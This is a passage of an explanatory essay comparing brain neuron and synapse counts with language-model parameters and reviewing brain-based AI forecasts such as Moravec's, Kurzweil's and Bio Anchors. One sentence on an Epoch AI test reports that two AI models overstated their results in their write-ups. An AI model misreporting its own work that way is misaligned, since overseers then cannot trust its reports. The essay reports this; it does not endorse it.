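With this exponent, doubling the brain's mass adds only about 50% more cortical neurons. In primates the exponent is 0.933, so doubling the mass adds about 90%. This is why a whale's brain can be much larger than a person's yet have far fewer cortical neurons. For a short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the species Mortensen studied, the formula gives about 3 billion, one-twelfth of Mortensen's figure.

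Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blamed the high estimates on samples that were too small. The earlier minke study had counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen's team counted an average of 198, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million in the whole neocortex. But this explanation seems incomplete, because small random samples should make some estimates too high and others too low. Mortensen's estimates for ten whales were all between 29 and 46 billion. If the true number is about 3 billion, something raised every estimate.

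There is still a good case for the lower figure, because it fits the pattern in related animals and the two methods roughly agree on how many other cells a minke whale's cortex contains. But the recount covered only one minke whale, and its team included Herculano-Houzel, whose hypothesis would be in doubt if the high counts were right. Nobody has yet dissolved a pilot whale's brain to count its cells, so pilot whales are weak evidence for either side.

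Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues had argued that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being cleverer. After the recount, they sensibly withdrew that argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), but still maintained that neuron counts are noisy predictors of ability.

### Crows and parrots

Birds provide better evidence because researchers have both counted their neurons and tested their abilities. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reported that parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and corvids, the crow family, also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. As a result, the larger species have at least as many forebrain neurons as some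 primates with much bigger brains. According to *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016), the study covered 28 species and found 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons in parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion in songbirds, which include the corvids.

This helps explain how an animal with a walnut-sized brain can compete with a monkey, and neuron counts fit this case better than brain size does. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* lists reasoning by analogy, memory for particular events and tool use among the abilities that corvids have shown.

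Some corvids also compare well with animals that have many more neurons. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests designed for apes and young children. The nine physical tasks included remembering where food was hidden and working out from a noise which container held it. The six social tasks included following a person's gaze and learning a solution by watching. By the age of four months, the ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orang-utans in tasks about quantities, causes, communication and social learning. A chimpanzee's cortex has about three times as many neurons as Lewis's highest figure for any songbird.

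The tests do not establish that ravens are as intelligent as apes. The people who tested the ravens had raised them, which may have helped the birds with tasks that depended on human signals. Some tasks also measure only the beginnings of a skill. As Pika and colleagues pointed out, an animal that follows someone's gaze may not understand what that person is thinking.

Neuron counts fit less well with a comparison of parrots and corvids, which have similar brain sizes and pack their neurons about equally densely. In one test of self-control, a bird has to reach food inside a transparent cylinder through an open end instead of pecking at the wall. Corvids succeeded in 96% of trials on average, but the parrots in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* succeeded in only 45%. The researchers concluded that the result did not support the idea that birds with more neurons in the pallium do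 better on cognitive tests, and suggested that the size of particular regions might predict performance better. They also asked whether the cylinder measures self-control well, so the result may be partly due to a flaw in the test.

### What a bee can do with under a million neurons

A honeybee worker has about 810,000 neurons, less than a hundred-thousandth of the human number. Yet bees have learned to add one to a number of items or subtract one from it, depending on which symbol they saw. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* describes these experiments and cautions that they do not show that bees can do more complex sums. Their sense of number also seems limited to small quantities. In *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013) reviewed the main experiments and found that insects consistently failed to tell apart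 quantities greater than four.

Even the bee may have more neurons than it needs for the counting part of the task. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* presents a network of four artificial neurons that can estimate how many items are in front of it. According to *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, a later model with a single artificial neuron matched the success rate of honeybees in a similar experiment.

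Such small networks can do this because they deal with items one at a time. Experiments suggest that bees do the same, even when all the items are in view, whereas mammals can take in a small number at a glance. The bee's method is slower but needs much less circuitry. An ability that sounds advanced may require very few neurons if the animal has a suitable method, so researchers cannot infer the number of neurons from the ability.

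Some tiny insects can fly, mate and search for hosts with even less. *Arthropod spatial cognition* mentions a wasp with only 215 brain neurons that still have nuclei. The same review reports that male honeybees, or drones, have about 1,150,000 neurons, over 40% more than the workers, although the workers have to find flowers and bring home the food.

People have 100,000 times as many neurons as bees and can do a vast number of things that bees cannot. The difference in size probably has something to do with that, but what bees can do undermines the idea that a count can be converted into a list of abilities.

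### Differences within a group or a species

Neuron counts might be more informative among closely related animals, whose brains have more in common, but even there larger animals tend to have more neurons. Caspar and colleagues calculated that body mass accounts for 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, and for about 90% among primates. Humans have roughly as many as expected for a primate of their weight. Some of a larger animal's neurons may therefore be needed to run its larger body and add little to its ability to solve problems.

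The same researchers described mixed evidence on whether extra neurons help. Wild birds with more neurons are more likely to invent new ways of feeding. Among guppies bred for different brain sizes, those with more neurons tend to do better on cognitive tests. A study of laboratory mice found no such relationship.

For people, the best evidence concerns brain volume. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of brain scans and intelligence tests, covering more than 26,000 people. It found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores associated with brain volume, about 6%.

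Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average on a test with a standard deviation of 15. For two people picked at random, guessing that the one with the larger brain scored higher would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The first study of this kind to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reported a correlation of 0.51, but later studies mostly found much weaker ones. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis with many reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the average somewhat. The relationship is real but modest, and a correlation cannot establish that the extra volume causes the higher scores.

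Brain volume is also only a rough proxy for the number of neurons or synapses. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied by 100% or more between people. Nobody has counted synapses in large numbers of living people and compared the counts with test scores, so scores could be more strongly related to synapse count than to brain volume.

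### Parameters compared with synapses

Several companies have published language models with about a trillion parameters. *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table* (akmaier) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion. A trillion parameters is 1% of the number of synapses in the human brain if the brain has 10^14, and 0.1% if it has 10^15.

The model uses only about 4% of its parameters, or 42 billion, to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of its parameters belong to groups called experts, a design known as a mixture of experts. For each token, a small selector network in each layer chooses which experts to use. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 384 experts in each of these layers and uses eight of them per token. The 42 billion also includes the parameters that process every token.

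The Beijing company Moonshot AI disclosed a much higher count in July 2026, when it released Kimi K3. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* gives the total as 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Share of 10^14 synapses | Parameters used per token | Share of 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 1% | 42 billion | 0.04% |
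| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8% | 104 billion | 0.1% |

The smaller shares exaggerate the contrast, because a brain does not use all its connections at once either. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 signal per synapse per second, perhaps only one in 40 of the brain's synapses, and at most about a quarter, receive a signal in the quarter of a second it takes to read a word.

Mixture-of-experts models also make it unclear whether to compare total parameters or only those active for each token. The total better measures what a model can store, and the active number better measures how much work it does on each token. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling-1T, another model with a trillion parameters, whose design needs about a seventh as much computation as one that uses every parameter for every token.

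If a parameter did correspond to a synapse, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would correspond to between 280 million and 2.8 billion neurons, at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. That is almost exactly the range for parrots. Kimi K3 can write essays and computer programs, which no parrot can do, but it has never had to learn to land on a branch, as parrots do. The counts are similar despite these differences because they don't measure what each network has learned.

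### Hinton's inference

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the methods used to train neural networks, drew a striking conclusion from the same ratio. In interviews in 2023, including one with MIT Technology Review in May, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The largest language models have at most about a trillion connections, and a human brain has about 100 trillion.
2. The models nevertheless know far more than any one person.
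3. So the way they learn may be better than the brain's at storing knowledge in connections.

The method he had in mind, backpropagation, calculates how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect the error in its next-token prediction. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Hinton had spent years looking for a way the brain might do something this precise, but nobody has found good evidence that it does. He had long assumed that making artificial networks more like brains would improve them, so his new view was a considerable change.

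The second premise is hard to deny if knowledge means facts one can state in words. A good language model can answer questions about medieval law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, and no person has learned as much about as many subjects. The conclusion is more doubtful, for two reasons.

One is that the models have seen far more text. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimated that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is more than 100,000 times as much, even allowing for tokens being shorter than words. A person who had read that much and remembered a small part of it would also know a great deal.

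Brains and language models face nearly opposite problems. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has about 100,000 synapses for each of them. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has 15 tokens for every parameter. The model has to fit a lot of information into few connections, whereas the brain has connections to spare and has to learn quickly from little experience. Hinton said in a 2014 online discussion that people have many more synapses than seconds of life.

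The model holds more knowledge per connection, but the child learns far more language per word of experience. Hinton replied to this in 2023 that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, so it should be compared with an educated adult rather than a newborn. That is a fair point about learning after training, but the training still required all that text.

The other reason for doubt is that synapses and parameters work differently. A synapse's effect depends on its recent activity and its position on the dendrite, and it keeps changing throughout life, whereas a parameter is one number that normally stays fixed after training. The brain also needs synapses for balance, recognising faces, and controlling the eyes and hands, and nobody knows how many store facts. If only 1% of them hold knowledge that a person could put into words, the brain's advantage in numbers disappears.

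Hinton's inference therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he suggested. Backpropagation can store an enormous amount of written knowledge in far fewer connections than the brain has, which is strong evidence that a machine does not need 10^14 connections to be useful or to hold more knowledge than a person. Whether backpropagation learns better than the brain depends on which resource is scarce.

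### When more parameters do help

Size has a much better record when engineers compare networks of the same design. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula described how badly the models predicted the next token:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

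L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Other researchers have disputed the exact exponents, but not the general pattern.

According to the formula, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18%. Adding parameters always helps, but it doesn't reduce the third term, so much of a large model's size adds little if the model is trained on too little data.

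Hoffmann's team tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind had used for an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. On a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly and Gopher 60%. Chinchilla did better with a quarter of the parameters because its developers had divided the computation better between model size and training data.

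Connection counts are a sound guide when the design stays the same and the data grow too, because larger networks then perform better by an amount engineers can predict. But the constants in the formula they use come from measurements of one family of models. Nobody has measured them for brains, so nobody can put 10^14 synapses into the formula and calculate how a person should perform. Prediction error is also an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show which problems a model will be able to solve. Better designs change the constants, which is one way algorithmic progress lets smaller models match older, larger ones.

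Similarly, in animals, connection counts are a better guide to ability when comparing brains built on a common plan, such as those of primates, than when comparing a raven with an ape or a bee with a whale.

### What AI systems did in late 2026

Some AI systems now do things that no person had managed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*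 (2026).

Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, in a remark quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result is particularly good evidence of ability because a computer can check every step, and because nobody had found the answer before, so Claude could not have copied it from its training data.

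Medical diagnosis allows a more direct comparison between people and a machine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which it described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same kinds of simulated case. They had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis, rather than receiving all the facts at the start.

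| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% correct | 36% correct, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

The hard cases favour a system with very broad knowledge, since a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer test of everyday medicine, and the gap there was smaller but still large. Both sets of cases were simulated, so the study did not measure how well anyone examines a patient or notices that the patient is getting worse.

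A test of AI models on AI research gave a much less impressive result in the same month. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

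This was one task, and models have improved quickly, so the result does not establish a lasting limit, but it does show how uneven their abilities were. Within a few weeks of each other, one AI system helped settle a mathematical question that had been open for 167 years, and others performed far worse than a method that human researchers had recently found. Models also still need far more text than a child does to learn a language.

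The successes establish the 2014 claim for some kinds of computation. Pocket calculators had already established it for arithmetic, but proving theorems and diagnosing illness are much closer to what people usually mean by thinking. Computer chips running trained networks can now outdo people at parts of both.

The machines of 2026 are better than the human brain at some tasks and worse at others, and no count of connections predicted which tasks these would be. The developers of the strongest models generally do not publish their parameter counts, so nobody outside the companies can compare those counts with the results. Publishing them would not solve the problem, because a single number can only place a machine above or below the brain overall.

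## How forecasts based on brain and hardware comparisons have fared

For about fifty years, people have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating the brain's computing speed and when machines would match it. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the method. The early forecasters predicted hardware fairly well, but the hardware arrived years before anyone could make it do what a brain does. A more careful forecast from 2020 now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because of an error unrelated to the brain.

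### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Hans Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold between the early 1970s and the 1990s. He still expected affordable hardware to match it between 2020 and 2030, because computers were also getting cheaper faster than he had predicted. In the early 1970s he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second, when the computers in AI laboratories managed about 10^6. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in ten years by connecting a million microprocessors. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

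The best-known version of the forecast is from Moravec (1998), who argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. A computer doing a million instructions per second could track a white line, and one a hundred times faster could follow a road. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions per second, and he checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but this is weak support for the estimate because he had no separate way to measure that share.

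Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than fast enough within a decade, and $1,000 machines to follow in the 2020s. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected supercomputers to have the necessary hardware by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. He also expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by the end of that decade, a computer that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

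| | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for a brain | 10^14 | 10^16 |
| Date forecast for supercomputers | About 2008 | 2010 |
| First supercomputer to reach the figure | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | K computer, 2011 |
| Date forecast for a $1,000 machine | 2020s | About 2020 |

Both did well on supercomputers. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 10^14 calculations per second. He told Computerwoche, a German trade paper, that two Japanese machines would reach 10^16 by 2010. Japan's K computer reached that speed about a year late.

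Moravec was also nearly right about cheap machines. The RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 for about $1,600, has a peak speed of 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was too optimistic. Per $1,000, this later card provides about 1/200 of the speed he predicted. It runs several times faster with less precise numbers, but still falls short of his forecast.

More powerful computers did not bring the abilities that forecasters expected. In 2005 driverless cars could finish a 132-mile desert course, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation. By 2011 IBM's Watson had won at Jeopardy!, but neural networks that learned to classify photographs well were still a year away. Andrej Karpathy, who later helped found OpenAI, recalled that progress in that period seemed to depend on better algorithms. In the same remark, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy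 said he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times as big.

Even if researchers had known the right method in 2005, their computers would have been too slow. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Running at full speed throughout, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 30 years for that, and the K computer about four months. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how fast a computer must be to run a finished mind, but creating one takes far more computation. Moravec recognized this difference and imagined factories where machines a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer would do the training, then copy the results into every robot. However, he did not account for the computation needed for training when he forecast his dates.

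Kurzweil knew that he needed an argument about software, because computing capacity is, in his words, "necessary but not sufficient" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*). He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he thought that within two decades researchers would understand how every region worked. AI Impacts objected that he had shown only that this understanding was growing quickly, and had not worked out whether it would be ready in time.

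Twenty years later, nobody had such a model of the brain, and the best AI systems had learned mainly from text. Even so, Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test has held up well. In 2025, researchers in San Diego had people chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a certain character. The participants took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on the 2029 date that requires much longer conversations, but he may well win it. A win would not be evidence for his method, because the AI systems did not develop by the route he relied on.

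He used a similar count to reach his other famous date, 2045, for what he called the Singularity. He estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, assuming 10 billion people at 10^16 each. He expected each year's new computers to match that total by the early 2030s and exceed it a billionfold by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts could not see why the Singularity should require that billionfold margin.

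### Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 article, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that such forecasts are incomplete because raw speed is not intelligence. A faster machine with the wrong program only gives the wrong answer sooner. He thought that human-level AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, which nobody can extrapolate from a graph. He liked to illustrate this with nuclear energy. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and by the next day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

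What happened after 2005 supports Russell's objection, but the objection does not imply that human-level AI is far off, since a missing idea can turn up at any time, as Szilard's did. Hardware also affects which ideas work. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them properly. Karpathy described a change after GPT-3, when researchers saw that training a bigger model of the same kind made it better at many tasks. By then, he said, he knew exactly what he would do with a computer ten times as big. Computing power predicts progress much better once people have a method that improves with scale.

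### How Bio Anchors worked

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, as Carlsmith did. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a project could afford to train such a model, so she avoided Moravec's and Kurzweil's mistake of considering only the computation needed to run one. Epoch AI published a summary that sets out her steps:

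1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train the model with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly methods will improve, computation will get cheaper and spending will grow.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount.

Cotra's forecast starts from the brain, which she treated as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. Because what counts as "training" a brain is debatable, she used six estimates of that amount, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

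| Anchor | What it takes as the brain's "training" | Middle estimate in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
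| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous activity of our ancestors since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra's middle estimate was much higher, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because it seemed unlikely that transformative AI could need so little compute without anyone having built it already.

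For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

The neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they multiply three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time an AI takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words. Cotra took the first quantity from the brain and calculated the number of examples from the network's size, using measurements of how much data artificial networks need. The remaining quantity, the effective horizon length, is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but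 might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra regarded the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and it varies by a factor of a billion across the three anchors.

At the second step, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

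The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the middle date to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### What the reviews found

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the middle date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's data to compare the model's inputs with what had happened since 2020. Scott Alexander reported the results in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

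The comparison uses effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the latest algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold per year. It grew 10.7-fold per year, because developers used 3.6 times as much computation each year and algorithms became three times as efficient. The forecasters were nearly right about spending and the price of chips, and made only a small mistake by not allowing for longer training runs. Their main mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% per year instead of 200%, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error in the growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

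Cotra had relied mainly on one study of algorithmic progress, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation photograph-classifying programs needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019 the best program needed a 44th as much as AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

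This adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while the most advanced models still had much room to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other and that many readers would want to change it.

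Increasing effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range, takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth per year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the middle date moved to 2030. Crox made this correction with hindsight, and 2030 has not arrived yet, so it should not count as a successful forecast.

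By the same arithmetic, a forecaster can get the date about right even with a poor estimate of the brain's speed. If Carlsmith's estimate were ten times too low, the date would move by less than two years at the growth rate Cotra expected, and by about one year at the actual rate. A thousandfold error would move it by only about three years at the actual rate.

If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold per year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it had reached about 10^29 FLOP by 2026, measured by 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor but several hundred times below the next one. Models at about that level helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is a reason to doubt that every striking intellectual ability requires as much computation as the higher anchors imply. It does not refute those anchors, since one can argue that transformative AI has not arrived.

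### Yudkowsky's criticism and Alexander's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the approach in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that we cannot infer how much computation a different design needs from how much biology used, and that averaging several such guesses does not improve them. He also expected new methods to invalidate the calculation. Someone trying to build an aeroplane in 1900, he argued, lacked knowledge that people had by 1920, and a smooth curve of improving efficiency would not have captured the difference. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then.

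Alexander conceded that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, but defended much of Cotra's method. He argued that no new paradigm had appeared by early 2026 and that AI had improved with effective compute much as she expected. In his view, the strange anchors had little effect on the forecast because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would have given nearly the same date. He concluded that one badly chosen input had spoiled an otherwise good forecast.

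His critics replied that averaging removes errors only if each estimate comes from a sound method. Multiplying five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer off by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. But if some of the guesses have no connection with the question, their errors cancel only by luck. The critics' best example is the estimate of how much computation nematodes performed, which has no obvious bearing on how much it takes to design a mind. Cotra gave that calculation a weight of 10%.

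They also argued that something had upset the trend. From 2024, developers improved results through test-time compute, which means letting models compute for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander had considered this change but thought it did not explain Cotra's error, because it was too small and affected a quantity she was not measuring. Others pointed out that long answers soon become expensive, so test-time compute also has limits.

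The critics are right about the anchors, because if removing nearly all of them barely changes the forecast date, the date is not evidence that they were sound. Alexander is right that effective compute was worth measuring, and that a forecaster in 2020 with the correct growth rates would have produced a startling and useful result. The model worked best where it relied on measurements of computers and algorithms.

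Two other critics saw the weakness early. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist pointed out that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, including one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra was too confident because she had used a single value for such inputs instead of a range. Her model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters considered most likely in early 2026.

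### Forecasts of a ceiling

Other forecasters have compared brains with hardware to argue that AI will soon stop improving. About five years after he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^21 FLOP/s, Tim Dettmers wrote that chips would reach hard limits on heat, transistor size and the speed of light "within a couple of years", still very far short of the brain. He thought another two orders of magnitude of improvement were realistic, and that ordinary computers would never have human-level intelligence.

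If he meant computation, AI soon exceeded that allowance. At the growth rate Epoch measured, training computation increases a hundredfold in less than four years, and it kept growing after that. His very high figure for the brain had made the remaining gap look impossible to close. He did add that he would expect AI about as early as other forecasters did if it only had to solve problems better than people on average and could make silly mistakes. The systems of 2026 fit that description reasonably well.

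Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* made a more cautious forecast for graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computation in AI. From data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, it predicted that performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, once transistors could no longer shrink. The forecast is for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. AI developers have moved to less precise numbers, which chips process much faster, so they can get more operations per second than the forecast suggests.

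In December 2025 Dettmers returned to the subject in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, this time basing his main argument on chips. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but moving data to the arithmetic units still takes a lot of time and energy, and far more over longer distances. Engineers could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP/s, he wrote, but no memory could supply it with data. The same problem limits brain simulations.

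He also argued that GPUs stopped becoming better value for money in about 2018. In his view, later gains came from one-time changes, such as placing memory closer to the processor and storing numbers in 16, then eight, then four bits. He thought few such gains remained, and he expected improvements in how whole racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

These limits mattered because he believed that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. Developers could afford those resources while chips were improving exponentially. Without such improvement, each further step would cost several times as much as the last, so he expected only one or two more years of scaling. A superintelligent AI would face the same limits, so it could not improve itself without bound.

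Dettmers still used the brain as an example of a physical limit. He claimed that human intelligence could not have gone any higher because a pregnant woman could not eat enough to feed two larger brains, her own and her baby's. Even if this is true, the limit does not apply to a machine powered by the grid.

Dan Fu, a vice-president at the AI company Together AI, published a reply within days. He argued, as summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that large training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, that chips running models for users often used less than 10%, and that better software could recover much of the rest. Fu added that existing models had been trained on old hardware, so their performance did not yet reflect what the newest chips could do. Fu and Dettmers later debated the question on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Fu again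 cited this unused capacity in response to Dettmers's claim about GPUs.

Fu's figures weaken the forecast of an early stop, but they do not remove the limit. Going from 20% to full use would give a fivefold gain, and training computation had been growing fivefold every 15 months. The actual gain would be smaller because the arithmetic units are often idle while they wait for data, the problem Dettmers described.

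The history of chips partly supports both Cotra and Dettmers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that through 2025 the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while their prices doubled about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled every two to two and a half years, roughly as Cotra had assumed. Memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, and memory per dollar about every ten years, so Dettmers was right that memory is falling behind. However, these averages cover a long period, so they cannot rule out that progress slowed after 2018, and they include gains from features that he thinks engineers cannot repeat.

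So far, the events of 2026 are strong evidence against a plateau in AI's abilities. When Epoch AI launched the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Dettmers had written that superintelligence would fill gaps in existing abilities without extending the frontier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not the work of a superintelligence, but it is hard to describe as filling a gap.

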